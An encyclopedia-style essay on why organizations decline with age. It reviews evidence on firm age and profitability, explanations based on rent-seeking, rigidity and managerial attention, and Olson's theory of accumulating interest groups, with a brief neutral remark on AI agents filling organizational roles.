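# Institutional sclerosis and internal rent-seeking in aging organizations

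## What it means for an organization to age

Organizational aging is a loss of performance or adaptability as an organization gets older. People complain that as companies, ministries, universities and charities age, administration grows, rules pile up, approvals take longer, and managers become hard to remove. In 1982 the economist Mancur Olson used the term institutional sclerosis for the slowing of growth in stable societies as interest groups accumulate, and writers have since applied it to single organizations. Some explanations attribute these problems to what staff want, while others attribute them to the way organizations work and imply that almost any staff would run into them.

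The word "aging" comes from biology, but a company, unlike a body, can replace all of its parts. It can change every employee, machine and rule, and sometimes its whole line of business, as Nokia did when it went from wood pulp to rubber to telephones. In *Firm age and performance*, a study of 10,930 listed firms, Loderer and Waelchli (2010) see no reason in principle why a firm should age, since people can restructure it whenever its needs change. If anything, experience ought to help, because a firm has time to learn from its own work and from its rivals, and to find out what it is good at. Yet the older firms in their data earn less on average than the younger ones.

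Company death rates don't show biological aging either. An adult's risk of dying rises steeply with age, but *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) found that a company's chance of disappearing in a given year was roughly the same whatever its age. The study followed more than 25,000 listed North American companies between 1950 and 2009, and half were gone after about a decade. These figures are limited evidence about decline, because mergers and acquisitions made up 45 percent of the disappearances and bankruptcies and liquidations only 8 percent, and a buyer may want a company because it is thriving. A company can also get worse at its work for thirty years without disappearing.

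Coad, Holm and colleagues (2018) remark in *Firm age and performance*, an introduction to a journal issue on the subject, that asking a firm's age may be as odd as asking how tall it is. They argue that age affects a firm only through things that build up over time, such as routines, reputation and rigidity.

An organization's age depends on which event counts as its birth. Loderer and Waelchli mostly count from the year a firm's shares began trading, which makes the median firm in their sample 10 years old; counting from incorporation makes it 23. Mergers create a second problem, because a legal entity can be young while the offices, habits and rules inside it are old. When AOL and Time Warner merged in 2000, the combined company entered the data as a new firm, although Time Warner's listing went back to 1964. Loderer and Waelchli checked that their results hold despite both problems.

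### Age apart from size, industry and managers

Old organizations are often large, so the effects of size can easily be mistaken for the effects of age. A company of 10,000 people needs more layers of management than a company of 50, even if both opened last year.

The effects of age can also be mistaken for effects of size, as they were for decades in the American debate over who creates jobs. The popular view that small firms grow fastest overlooked how many of them were new. *Who Creates Jobs?* (Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda, 2010) examined Census Bureau records on private firms outside farming from 1976 to 2005. It found that smaller firms grew faster, but that the systematic link between size and growth vanished once age was taken into account. In 2005 start-ups added about 3.5 million jobs while the private sector as a whole added about 2.5 million, so existing firms, taken together,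 lost jobs.

Loderer and Waelchli guard against the same mistake by holding size constant and by repeating the analysis on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Older firms still do worse. Coad and colleagues are sceptical of this sort of adjustment because the factors researchers hold constant are often effects of age that in turn affect performance. For example, if surviving makes a firm big, and being big brings advantages, then comparing firms of equal size leaves out a benefit of age but still counts the drawbacks. That objection is fair if the aim is to learn whether old firms are worse off overall. It is weaker against the narrower claim that something besides size harms firms as they age.

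Two other possible explanations are easier to deal with. The first is that old firms may be in old industries, such as steel. Loderer and Waelchli therefore measure each firm against the median of its own industry in the same year, which removes any decline that the whole industry shares. The second is that old firms may have older bosses. Their bosses are only slightly older, with an average chief executive age of 56 in the older half of firms and 53 in the younger half. The overall pattern remains after allowing for the age and tenure of executives and directors. It also remains among firms whose chief executive has been in the job for less than four years, which suggests that a new chief executive does not undo the effects of a firm's age.

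### Rent and rent-seeking

Several explanations of organizational aging use the economic concept of rent, a payment or advantage above what it takes to keep a person or resource in its present use. In an example from Econlib's economics encyclopedia, someone earns $150,000 but would stay in the job for anything over $130,000, so $20,000 of the salary is rent.

Rent-seeking means spending effort to capture a larger share of existing wealth instead of creating more. The rent itself only moves wealth from one side to the other, so the waste comes from the effort spent competing for it. Gordon Tullock described the mechanism in 1967 and Anne Krueger named it in 1974. Both were writing about governments and the favors they hand out.

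Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, gives the example of ten contenders for a $100,000 prize, and the same arithmetic applies within a company. Suppose head office has $100,000 of spare budget to give to one of its ten departments, and the money would be equally valuable to the company in any of them. Each department has a one-in-ten chance, so it is worth its head's while to spend up to $10,000 of staff time on slides, forecasts and lunches with the finance director. If all ten spend that much, the company loses $100,000 of working time just to decide which department gets the money.

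Total waste of this kind is a benchmark that assumes contenders are indifferent to risk and the judge has no favorites. Tollison thinks a smaller loss is more realistic. A bribe would waste less of the company's resources, because it transfers money without using up work. If a department had won the budget by designing a better product, its effort would count as profit-seeking, which adds to total wealth.

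Tollison doubts that the idea of rent-seeking applies well outside government. People who compete for a promotion or a university place usually produce something of value along the way. The same could be true of the ten departments: if their slides showed head office who could make the best use of the money, then part of the $100,000 bought information. Still, a budget round looks more like an official handing out licences than like a market, because the sum is fixed and one office decides. Finance researchers have applied the term within firms. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, by Scharfstein and Stein, models division managers whose rent-seeking wins them bigger investment budgets instead of higher pay.

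### Principals, agents and hidden information

Why doesn't head office just forbid the lobbying and give each department what it needs? Mostly because it does not know what each department needs. Economists study this situation as a relation between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. Shareholders are principals to a chief executive, who is in turn a principal to the heads of divisions. (The economist's agent is anyone who acts on another's behalf; an AI agent is a piece of software, which may or may not stand in that relation to someone.)

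The agent's private information comes in two main kinds. With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does, such as how carefully an inspector works. With hidden knowledge, the agent knows something the principal does not, such as how many people a job really takes. Delegation makes private information hard to avoid, because principals usually hire specialists who know more than they do. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed that "the principal can never hope to completely check the agent's performance." *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defined agency costs, which cover both the expense of monitoring the agent and the loss that remains despite the monitoring.

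Laffont and Martimort (2001) show in *The Theory of Incentives I* that an incentive problem requires both conflicting objectives and information spread among different people. Suppose a repair department needs eight people in a quiet year and twelve in a busy one. If its head wants a large department but the principal can see the workload, the principal grants eight or twelve as the year requires. If only the head can see the workload but wants exactly what the principal wants, the head reports it truthfully. Economists call this second arrangement a team. Its members may still fail to get the right facts to the right person in time, but none of them has a reason to mislead. If the head wants a large department and only the head can see the workload, the head reports every year as busy.

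### Two families of explanation

Loderer and Waelchli offer two reasons why firms might age, and stress that they could both be true. One is rent-seeking. Given enough time, groups inside a firm find each other and organize to protect their share, much as Olson thought interest groups do in a country. The other is rigidity. A successful firm turns what worked into procedures and best practice, which make its work more reliable but also make it harder to notice when something different would work better. Some symptoms fit both accounts. For example, old firms spend less on research, which could be because procedures stifle it or because managers prefer a quiet life.

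A later paper shows how far an explanation can go without any shirking or scheming. Loderer, Stulz and Waelchli (2013), in *Limited Managerial Attention and Corporate Aging*, model a chief executive with a fixed amount of time *L* to divide between two activities. Time *e* goes to developing new lines of business, which pay *A* with probability *p(e)*. The rest goes to running the existing business, which pays *B* with probability *q(L − e)*. More time on an activity raises its chance of success, but each extra hour adds less than the hour before. The executive receives a fixed share of whatever the firm makes, and so does best for both by dividing the time so that the last hour is worth the same in either use:

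*p′(e) · A = q′(L − e) · B*

As a young firm turns its ideas into factories and products, *B* rises and *A* falls, so the executive spends more time on the existing business and less on new business. Suppose the chance of success in each activity equals the square root of the share of time it gets. When *A* and *B* are equal, new business gets half of the executive's time. When *B* is twice *A*, it gets a fifth, and when *B* is three times *A*, a tenth. As the firm becomes better at what it already does, it becomes worse at finding new business. *Firm Rigidities and the Decline in Growth Opportunities*, a related 2017 paper, models firms that organize themselves optimally to run what they own and become more formal and less flexible as a result.

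In 2010, Loderer and Waelchli took weaker governance and higher executive pay in older firms as signs of rent-seeking. Three years later, with Stulz, they found little evidence that managers of older firms were entrenched and enriching themselves. Executive pay was no further out of line than in younger firms, and older firms returned more cash to shareholders.

### Motive premises and structural premises

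The assumptions behind every explanation of this sort can be divided into motive premises and structural premises. Motive premises concern what staff want, such as pay, status or an easy life. Structural premises concern how the organization works, such as who knows what, who decides and what gets deleted. The test is to replace the motive premises with the assumption that staff want only to advance the organization's goals, and see whether the decline still happens.

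A department can keep growing for quite different reasons. Suppose the head's salary and standing depend on the number of people in the department, and nobody above can check the workload. Each year the head asks for two more posts and gets them. The motive premise is that the head wants a larger department, and the structural premise is that the workload is hidden. This growth needs both premises, because a head without that wish would stop asking, and the requests would fail if the workload became visible.

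In the other version, the department starts with ten people. Every year two new tasks arrive, each needing one person, and one old task stops being useful. The department has a procedure for creating posts but none for abolishing them, and no one is responsible for doing so. After ten years it has thirty people, ten of whom do work that no longer serves any purpose. An unselfish head would not change this result, because it depends on how the department is structured and not on the head being selfish.

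Real models seldom separate structural premises cleanly from premises about motive. The chief executive in the attention model seems selfless, with interests that match the firm's, but the model also assumes that the executive serves for a single period and that no contract can reward later results. The missing contract is a structural premise. The model also has a motive premise, which is that the executive cares only about income and so has no reason to look past that period. An executive who cared about the firm's distant future would presumably give new business more time.

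The test matters in practice because some organizations may soon have workers without the usual human wants. AI staff are AI agents that fill roles people would otherwise fill, such as in purchasing, customer support or programming. They have no salary, pension or career to advance, and they do not get tired.

Agents share other traits with the people they replace. Each has an assigned role, sees only some of the organization's information, and works under rules that someone else wrote, perhaps for a problem that no longer exists. Conflict in Laffont and Martimort's theory requires only differing objectives, not greed. An agent instructed to cut purchasing costs can come into conflict with one instructed to keep every customer happy, even if neither wants anything for itself.

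## Do firms perform worse as they get older?

On average, listed American firms slowly become less profitable as they age. The same small group of finance researchers has given different answers about when the decline starts and what causes it.

The main evidence on profits is the 2010 study by Loderer and Waelchli. It covers 10,930 firms between 1978 and 2004, a total of 82,845 firm-years (one firm observed for one year). They measure gross margins, return on assets and Tobin's q. Return on assets is a firm's operating profit for the year, before depreciation, as a percentage of the book value of its total assets. Tobin's q is the market value of the firm's assets divided by their book value, and it is high when investors expect growth. Loderer and Waelchli compare each figure with the industry median.

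Firms that listed in 1950 may always have differed from firms that listed in 1995, so simply comparing old firms with young ones would not isolate the effect of aging. Loderer and Waelchli therefore use firm fixed effects, a method that estimates how each firm changes relative to its own baseline as it ages. They also control for size, financial constraints, share-price volatility, diversification, capital spending and the previous year's profitability.

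With all of this held constant, return on assets falls by about 0.15 percentage points a year in the first ten years after listing and by about 0.10 points a year after that. The average return is 12.2 percent, so people inside the firm would probably not notice one year's fall.

The control for the previous year's profitability makes the fall look smaller than it is. If age has already lowered last year's profit, holding that profit constant hides part of the damage. In simplified form, with *y* for profitability, the equation is:

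*y(t) = ρ · y(t − 1) + β · age(t) + other factors*

Here *ρ* is the share of last year's profitability that carries over, and *β* is the direct effect of one more year. If *y* is falling steadily, it changes by *β / (1 − ρ)* each year. The study's estimate of *ρ* is about 0.41, so a direct effect of −0.15 becomes a fall of about 0.25 points a year. That agrees with Loderer and Waelchli's results without the control, where profitability falls by 0.29 points a year in the first five years and 0.21 in the next five. Over the first 20 years the loss is 3.3 points, more than a quarter of the average return.

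The fall is much less regular than these averages suggest. Between 1986 and 1995, return on assets rose during a firm's first five years on the stock market and then hardly moved, so the overall decline comes from the years before 1986 and after 1995. Manufacturers showed no clear fall in return on assets, although their Tobin's q fell. Utilities' returns rose with age, perhaps because older utilities have more influence with their regulators.

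In a 2009 draft of the study, Loderer and Waelchli reported that firms begin to underperform their industry's median roughly 15 years after listing, but that age did not affect stock returns. Both results can be true if investors expect the decline, because the share price then already reflects it.

### Costs, growth and investment

Loderer and Waelchli also estimated how much an otherwise typical firm changes, relative to its industry, between 5 and 30 years after listing.

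| Measure | Change from age 5 to age 30 | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of goods sold, % of sales | +4.1 points | 65.6 |
| Overhead, % of market value of assets | +9.3 points | 30.2 |
| Yearly sales growth, % | −11.4 points | 8.7 |
| Research and development, % of sales | −0.9 points | 5.3 |
| Investment, % of assets | −4.0 points | 8.1 |
| Age of plant and equipment, years | +0.2 | 4.7 |

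According to the study's text, older firms spend 1.4 points more on research, but every age coefficient for research is negative, and the conclusion also describes a fall. The coefficients add up to a fall of 0.93 points from age 5 to age 30, and of about 1.4 points from listing to age 30, so the text has both the wrong sign and the wrong starting age. Its figure for investment, a fall of 11.2 points, has the same wrong starting age; the fall from age 5 is 4.0 points.

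Growth changes most as firms age. A newly listed firm's sales grow 16.9 points faster than its industry's, but after nine years its sales grow more slowly than the industry median. Some of this slowdown is not a sign of decay. Firms tend to list when they have something new to sell, and no product can keep winning customers at that rate.

The overhead figure comes closest to the usual complaint about swelling administration, but it is a poor measure of it. Loderer and Waelchli divide overhead by the market value of the firm's assets, which drops relative to book value as firms age. A firm that spent the same amount on administration every year could therefore show a rising ratio because investors had come to expect less of it. The ratio of cost of goods sold to sales does not have this problem, so its rise of 4.1 points is better evidence that older firms have become more expensive to run.

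### Rent-seeking or rigidity

Loderer and Waelchli tested for rent-seeking by measuring oversight, reasoning that insiders could take more from older firms only if oversight was weak. They used a governance index on which a higher score means weaker shareholder rights. Between ages 5 and 30, a firm's score rises by 1.8, against a median of 9. Its board gains 2.7 directors, and its chief executive's yearly pay rises by about $64,000 in 1978 dollars, against a median of $328,000. The rise in pay is clear only between years 6 and 10 and after year 30.

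Rent-seeking would produce all of this, but most of it could also happen without rent-seeking. Takeover defenses, for example, are rules, and the rigidity explanation predicts that rules will accumulate. A board might grow because adding a director is easier than removing one. Loderer and Waelchli count slower hiring as a possible sign that managers want a quiet life, but they concede that a firm that can't keep up with its competitors would also hire less.

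The test also covers only the top of the firm, so a governance index would not pick up rent-seeking by divisions, professions or departments. Two firms with the same board and the same shareholder rights could differ widely in how hard their divisions fight over the budget.

Profitability still falls as firms age when the chief executive has served for less than four years. This counts against any explanation that depends on one boss who has stayed too long. Rigid procedures or factions lower down could still explain the decline, because both outlast a change at the top. The test compares firms of different ages that all have a fairly new chief executive, rather than following each firm through a succession, so it could miss a modest improvement after the change.

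### The limited-attention explanation

Three years later, they and Stulz favored a different explanation, that the existing business takes up more and more of the chief executive's limited time. Their main prediction is about Tobin's q, because q reflects the growth investors expect.

They tested it on 10,219 firms between 1978 and 2009, excluding utilities and financial companies. Typical q falls from 2.07 four years after listing to 1.82 after seventeen years, or almost 1 percent a year. Only 30 percent of firms ever exceed the highest q of their first four years, after adjusting for industry and market movements.

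Many theories could explain a falling q, so the researchers looked for events that should change how executives spend their time. Many American states passed business combination laws, which make a hostile buyer wait before merging with a company in which it has acquired a large stake. If q declined because managers of old firms were exploiting their shareholders, protection from takeover should make the decline steeper. Under the attention model, it should make the decline less steep. Outsiders can judge how well a firm runs its factories more easily than they can judge its unfinished ideas, so an executive who fears a takeover concentrates on the factories and has more time for the ideas once the firm is protected.

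The decline did become gentler, with the coefficient linking q to the logarithm of age going from −0.33 without such a law to −0.12 with one. This counts against the view that old firms decline because their managers are too secure. It supports the attention explanation less than it may seem to, because part of the gentler slope comes from lower values for young firms. On the study's coefficients, firms listed for less than about 18 years were worth less under these laws, and older firms were worth more.

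Similarly, q fell more slowly with age in industries where import tariffs had been cut. Cheaper imports reduce what a firm earns from its existing products, which should push the executive towards new ones. In states that strictly enforce non-compete clauses, which stop employees from moving to a rival, q was lower in older firms. Loderer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of hiring inventive people from elsewhere.

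They also re-examined the signs of rent-seeking. Older firms still had larger boards and worse governance scores, but controlling for both did not remove the decline in q. Chief executives of older firms earned less than those of younger ones after a standard model of executive pay controlled for other influences. Older firms also held less cash, whereas managers who wanted to waste money would presumably hold on to it.

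The 2013 paper also reverses the earlier one on efficiency, reporting that older firms have higher sales per dollar of assets and lower costs of goods sold per employee. Neither measure is convincing. A firm that hired more staff to produce the same goods would have lower costs per employee but be less efficient. Sales per dollar of assets can rise because a firm has stopped buying new machines and the book value of its old ones is shrinking.

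Loderer and colleagues also find that return on assets rises until about 12 years after listing and then falls, whereas in the earlier study it fell from the start. The earlier study compares each firm with its own baseline, while the later one compares different firms within an industry. In both, profitability eventually falls. In the later study, older firms are also less likely to have a loss-making year, so on average they seem to drift towards ordinary results rather than failure.

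By 2017 the explanation had changed again. *Firm Rigidities and the Decline in Growth Opportunities* makes the same predictions about competition but attributes the decline to rigidity instead of the executive's limited time. If the same pattern can support both explanations, the competition tests cannot show whether the decline comes from a busy executive or a rigid organization. To find out, researchers would need to record how executives spend their time and check whether firms that free up that time find more new business.

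### Are old firms well managed?

In a companion paper, *The End of the Corporate Life Cycle*, Loderer and Waelchli (2013) used the takeover market to judge how well old firms are run. Among the same 10,219 firms, they found that older ones were less likely to go bankrupt or be bought, the opposite of what they had expected. A firm's risk of disappearing in a given year falls by as much as 35 percent between ages 5 and 25. Daepp and colleagues found no such fall in their raw count of company deaths, but Loderer and Waelchli's estimate holds size, profitability and several other characteristics constant.

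Loderer and Waelchli attribute older firms' lower risk of bankruptcy to learning, reputation and easier access to credit. They argue that old firms are taken over less often because they are comparatively well managed and have limited agency problems, so a buyer has little to improve. The lower takeover risk comes from older firms in established markets with few opportunities for growth, a group that in 2009 included Coca-Cola, McDonald's and Procter & Gamble. Once they allow for this group, age no longer affects the risk of takeover. They also checked whether the managers of old firms were keeping buyers out, but neither formal defenses nor the absence of golden parachutes (large payments to executives who lose their jobs in a takeover) explained the result.

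This is indirect evidence of good management. A buyer might leave an old firm alone because it is well run, but also because its habits would be too hard to change. According to the paper, older firms seem to lack the resources for strategic change, which makes them unattractive to merge with. Their specialization also makes them more likely than younger firms to fail when their whole industry is in distress.

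### Learning in the early years

None of these studies covers the period in which age probably matters most. Coad (2016) concludes in *Firm age*, a survey of the field, that the most interesting effects occur in the first five to seven years of a firm's life. About half of new firms close within three or four years. A new firm has no routines, so it has to solve every problem as it comes up, and it has no reputation with customers or lenders. As it learns, it works faster and makes fewer mistakes. Its risk of closing drops quickly and then levels off after about seven years.

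Most stock-market data begin after this stage. Half of the firms in the 2010 study were at least eight years old when they listed, and all had done well enough to sell shares to the public. For this reason, Coad advises caution with results based on years since listing. One of Loderer and Waelchli's checks suggests that the sample leaves out a period of early improvement. Among the few firms that were still less profitable than their industry in their first year after listing, performance improved for about nine years, most clearly in Tobin's q, before declining.

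The evidence on productivity is more mixed than the evidence on growth. In a study of American factories that Coad reviews, Dunne found almost no relation between a plant's age and its use of advanced technology, which doesn't fit well with the idea that old plants are stuck with old methods. Foster and colleagues found that young producers charge lower prices than established ones, so productivity calculated from sales revenue overrates older producers by counting their higher prices as higher output. In research on innovation, older firms take out more patents, but other inventors cite those patents less, and the firms mostly build on their own earlier work.

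Coad also separates two ways in which age could harm a firm. Senescence is the buildup of rules and structures inside the firm, whatever happens outside. Obsolescence occurs when tastes or technology move away from what the firm is good at. If obsolescence were the main cause, performance should decline fastest with age where technology changes fastest. But Loderer and Waelchli found that return on assets fell by 2.8 points between ages 5 and 30 both in the third of industries that spend most on research and in the third that spend least. That favors senescence, though they point out that high-technology firms may be better at coping with change.

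### Survivor selection and the size of the effect

Weak firms tend to disappear, and this can make age look good for firms even if no firm ever changes. Take four firms with productivity of 2, 4, 6 and 8, which average 5. If the two weakest close, the average of the survivors is 7. Coad writes this for a group of *N* surviving firms as:

*dπ̄ / d(age) > 0, although dπᵢ / d(age) = 0 for every firm i*

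Here *πᵢ* is one firm's productivity and *π̄* is the average among the survivors. Selection of this kind hides decline. Loderer and colleagues think it affects their results on q, because firms with good growth prospects are less likely to be taken over, and those that stay in the sample raise the average q of older firms.

Selection can also make firms appear to decline with age when they don't. Loderer and Waelchli describe how takeovers could do this. If acquirers prefer young firms and buy the poor performers among them, the weak young firms disappear while the weak old ones remain. The surviving young firms then perform better on average than the old ones, even if no firm gets worse with age. This is a serious possibility because Loderer and Waelchli find that takeovers become rarer as firms age.

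To test for selection, they repeated the analysis using only firms that were more profitable than their industry's median, which takeovers should not be weeding out for poor performance. The yearly coefficients over the first 20 years add up to a fall in return on assets of about 2.0 points for these firms, against 2.3 in the full sample. Both figures are below 3.3 because they include the control for the previous year's profit. On that comparison, selection accounts for only about a tenth of the decline. This check is rough because choosing firms by their profits can distort an estimate of how profits change.

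Firms may also choose to list when they are doing unusually well, in which case some decline afterwards is just a return to normal. Loderer and Waelchli reply that the decline lasts 20 years and also appears when they count age from incorporation. The long duration is a good argument, but the second point adds little, because fixed effects compare a firm only with itself, and within a firm, years since listing and years since incorporation increase at the same rate.

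The 2010 method has a more basic problem, which Loderer and colleagues mention in a footnote to the later paper. A firm followed from 1980 to 2000 ages 20 years as 20 calendar years pass, so an analysis with a separate baseline for every firm and every year cannot distinguish a steady effect of age from a steady trend over time. Measuring firms against their industry helps by removing changes that affect the whole industry. For q, Loderer and colleagues also replaced age in years with a simple division into older and younger firms, and still found a decline with firm fixed effects included. This check does not cover return on assets.

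Coad's objection that holding size constant can hide a benefit of age matters less for the 2010 results, in which larger firms were less profitable. If firms grow as they age, leaving size out would probably make the decline with age look worse.

The estimated effect of another year on profits already includes whatever the firm learned in that year, so learning needs no separate deduction. Taking a tenth off the 3.3 points for selection leaves a loss of roughly 3 points of return on assets over 20 years, from an average of about 12. That is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle, because the fall was close to zero between 1986 and 1995 and profits rise for the first 12 years in the later paper. The decline in q, at about 1 percent a year, is more certain. It appears in 24 of the 38 industries that Loderer and colleagues examined, and q clearly rises with age in only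 two (textiles, and soft drinks and candy).

The limited-attention explanation assumes that the chief executive wants income now and wants to keep the job when a takeover threatens. It also assumes that one person's hours are limited, that the existing business becomes more valuable as the firm ages, and that outsiders can judge current operations more easily than new ideas. Without self-interest, the executive would no longer neglect new ideas just to impress investors. But the existing business would still take up more of the executive's time as it grew, because an extra hour would do the most good there.

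## How interest groups accumulate: Olson's theory and its tests

The idea that groups inside an aging firm organize to protect their share comes from Mancur Olson, who developed it for whole countries in two books. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why people with a common interest often fail to act on it. *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) builds on that to argue that stable countries gradually accumulate organized groups and grow more slowly as a result. Economists and political scientists have tested the second book's argument many times, mostly on countries and American states.

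### Why groups form slowly

Suppose a trade association persuades the government to put a tariff on imported steel. Every domestic steelmaker can then charge more, including those that gave the association nothing, so each has a reason to let the others pay for the lobbying, which economists call free-riding. Olson applies the same reasoning to strikes in *How Bright are the Northern Lights?*, a 1990 book on Sweden that restates the theory. If a strike wins higher wages at a mine, every miner there gets them, including those who never joined the picket line.

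The condition for contributing is simple. If a contribution costs a member *c* and raises the whole group's gain by *V*, and the member receives a fraction *f* of that gain, then contributing pays only when

*f · V > c*

In an industry with three equal firms, *f* is one third. A firm gains from paying for a $1 million lobbying campaign alone if the campaign brings the industry more than $3 million. With 1,000 equal firms, it would have to bring in more than $1 billion. In a small group, members can also see who isn't paying and bargain until everyone does. If one member is much larger than the rest, it may pay for everything while the others free-ride. Heckelman (2007), in *Explaining the Rain*, likens this pattern to the game of chicken.

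Large groups need something more, which Olson called selective incentives. These are rewards that go only to people who contribute, or penalties that fall only on those who don't. A professional association might sell its members cheap insurance, and a union might make membership a condition of the job or rely on coworkers to shun anyone who crosses a picket line.

Such arrangements take time and some luck. Groups need money for rewards, and people resist penalties. Many groups wait decades before they have both a capable leader and a good opportunity. Olson gives the example of Jimmy Hoffa, later a powerful American union leader, who worked in a Michigan warehouse as a young man. Hoffa and his friends chose to strike when a large load of strawberries arrived on a hot June day, and the managers gave in before the fruit could spoil.

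The order in which groups organized fits the theory fairly well. Learned professions organized before manual workers, and skilled workers before unskilled ones. Olson knew of no society in which the unemployed or the very poor had organized. Wealth alone could explain much of this, but not why buyers of luxury goods, who are rich but numerous and scattered, have no organization either.

Once a group offers selective incentives, such as insurance or the right to work, it can outlive its original purpose because members still find those benefits worth the dues. A country that avoids upheaval therefore gains groups faster than it loses them.

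### When a damaging demand pays

An organized group could use its strength to make the whole country richer. Olson's argument that it usually won't depends on the share of national income that its members earn. Call that share *s*. Suppose the group can obtain a transfer *D* from everyone else, at the price of a loss *L* in national income. The members receive all of *D* but bear only their share of the loss, *sL*. They come out ahead when

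*D − sL > 0*, or *L < D/s*

| Group's share of national income | Largest loss worth causing for a $1 million transfer |
|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million |
| 10% | $10 million |
| One third | $3 million |
| One half | $2 million |

Small groups also have little incentive to pay for reforms that benefit everyone. If a group with 1 percent of national income pays for such a reform, it gets 1 percent of the benefit, so the reform has to be worth more than 100 times its cost for the group to gain. Olson used the term "distributional coalitions" for groups that rely on redistribution.

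The table gives the most damage a group would tolerate, and the actual damage may be far smaller. A plain cash payment wouldn't cost society much more than the cash, but Olson observes that coalitions hardly ever ask for one. Doctors, for example, lobby for rules about who may practice rather than for a government check that keeps coming after they give up medicine, because voters would notice the check. One vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study public affairs and can mistake a tariff or a licensing rule for a measure that serves the general good. These measures do more damage than a cash payment because they delay new methods and keep people and money in the favored trade even when both would produce more elsewhere.

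Unlike a small group, a group with a third or half of national income bears much of the damage its demands cause. Olson called such groups encompassing. His main examples were Sweden's trade union confederation, the LO, and the country's employers' federation. But he warned that over time an encompassing organization tends to break up or fall under the control of a small part of its membership.

The 1982 book draws nine implications from all this. The main ones are:

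- Stable societies accumulate more organized groups over time.
- Small groups organize first and have more power than their numbers would suggest.
- On balance, special-interest groups lower efficiency and total income, and make politics more divisive.
- Encompassing groups have some reason to want the whole society to prosper.
- Coalitions make decisions more slowly than their individual members would.
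- Coalitions slow the adoption of new technology and the movement of resources to new uses, which lowers the rate of growth.

A loss of efficiency could make a country poorer once without causing further decline. Olson's theory can explain decline that continues year after year only through interest groups' effect on technology and the movement of resources.

### Germany, Japan and Britain

Olson's best-known case is the period after the Second World War, when West Germany and Japan grew so quickly that people spoke of economic miracles, while Britain grew slowly. Olson argued that dictatorship, defeat and occupation had eliminated the interest groups in West Germany and Japan, while Britain's had survived.

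British groups were also narrow. Greenspun's *how rich countries die* (2009) quotes a passage from Olson's book describing factories with many separate unions, each holding a monopoly over one craft. Olson rejected the idea that the British were somehow unsuited to growth, since Britain was the fastest-growing country in the world between 1750 and 1850.

A comparison of three countries is weak evidence, and a bombed economy can grow quickly just by recovering. The economist Peter Murrell therefore compared industries. If old interest groups were holding Britain back, it should have lagged less behind West Germany in new industries, where groups had had little time to form, and Murrell found that it did. His comparison rules out anything that slowed all British industries equally. It doesn't fully rule out war damage, because old German industries that had to rebuild with modern equipment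 would produce the same pattern.

*Interest associations and economic growth* (Unger and van Waarden, 1999) makes the most detailed challenge to Olson's historical account. Its records on business associations in nine countries show that in 1985 the average association was 67 years old in West Germany and 64 in Austria, against 58 in Britain, 54 in Sweden and 49 in Canada. If war had destroyed the older German and Austrian associations, associations there should have been younger than in the other countries.

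They argue that war creates interest groups. A government that has to ration steel or hand out export licenses needs someone in each industry to deal with, so it encourages firms to organize. The formation of new trade associations peaked during the First World War in the Netherlands, Canada and the United States. The Nazis replaced free unions with compulsory bodies. After 1945, many "new" associations in the countries they had ruled were continuations of older ones.

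An Olsonian can partly answer this by pointing out that the associations' ages include those of their direct predecessors. An association that the Nazis dissolved and its members later refounded can therefore count as old even if it had lost its staff, money and allies in government. Olson's theory depends on an association's power, which its founding date measures poorly.

The postwar groups were also broader. Between 1933 and the years just after the war, the number of national union confederations fell from eight to four in Germany and from three to one in Austria. Groups with a larger *s* tolerate less damage, so defeat could have helped growth by merging groups instead of destroying them. But Unger and van Waarden point out a problem with this defense of the theory. If even small groups take decades to organize, nationwide ones should take longest and appear in the most stable countries.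 Olson used encompassing groups to explain German success without a good account of where they came from.

### Do groups keep accumulating?

A second objection, which bears more directly on aging, is that the number of interest groups can fall over time. According to figures that Unger and van Waarden take from Visser and Waddington, the number of British trade unions peaked in 1920 and had fallen to a quarter of that peak by 1985. In Sweden the number fell to 37 percent of its 1931 peak, and in the Netherlands to 68 percent of its 1932 peak. Fewer new unions were founded, more merged, and the survivors grew. The average British union had about 1,300 members in the 1890s and almost 27,000 in the early 1980s.

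If groups merge as a country ages, *s* rises and *D/s* falls, so an old country might suffer less from its interest groups than a middle-aged one. But even at 27,000 members, the average British union covered only about a thousandth of the country's workers, and a group that small would still accept a loss to society hundreds of times larger than its own gain. The mergers show that counting groups is a bad way to measure sclerosis, but not that British unions had become encompassing.

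Unger and van Waarden also doubt that more groups means more influence. If steelmakers want a tariff on steel and carmakers oppose it, a government that hears from both may be freer to decide for itself than one that hears only from steelmakers. American agencies that regulated a single industry, such as the Interstate Commerce Commission with the railroads, were prone to capture by that industry. Later agencies that regulated many industries, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, could play one interest off against another. Olson's best reply is that consumers and taxpayers pay for most transfers and seldom organize. Carmakers will fight a steel tariff, but few companies have much reason to fight the licensing of hairdressers.

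Sweden is a difficult case for both sides. Gustafsson (1986), in *Rise and Decline of Nations*, points out that the country grew strongly between 1870 and 1970 while its distributional coalitions were well organized. Olson answered that the Swedish groups were encompassing, and that Sweden relied less than other countries on hidden favors such as tariffs on manufactures. He also cited later work by Calmfors and Driffill, and by DeLong and Jonung, which found that unemployment was lower in countries with either encompassing organizations or competitive labor markets than in countries between those extremes.

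Gustafsson finds little support for the argument about encompassing groups either. *Organizational Behavior and Economic Growth* (Rasch and Sørensen 1986) uses game theory to show that encompassing organizations can still free-ride on one another. Two federations that each bear half of the damage from inflation may both push for higher pay, each hoping the other holds back. Rasch and Sørensen also think small organizations in Norway could well behave productively, given how the country's institutions work. This suggests that *s* is only one influence on how a group behaves.

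### American states

The fifty states share a currency, a federal government and much of their law, which makes them easier to compare than countries. Olson, working with Kwang Choi, measured each state's age from its admission to the Union, but restarted the count after the Civil War for the Confederate states. In older states, a larger share of employees belonged to unions, and incomes grew more slowly between 1946 and 1978.

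Other trends of those decades could also explain this result. The old states are mostly in the Northeast and the young ones mostly in the West, and Americans were moving west and south for many reasons, including sunshine and cheap land. Poorer states were also catching up with richer ones.

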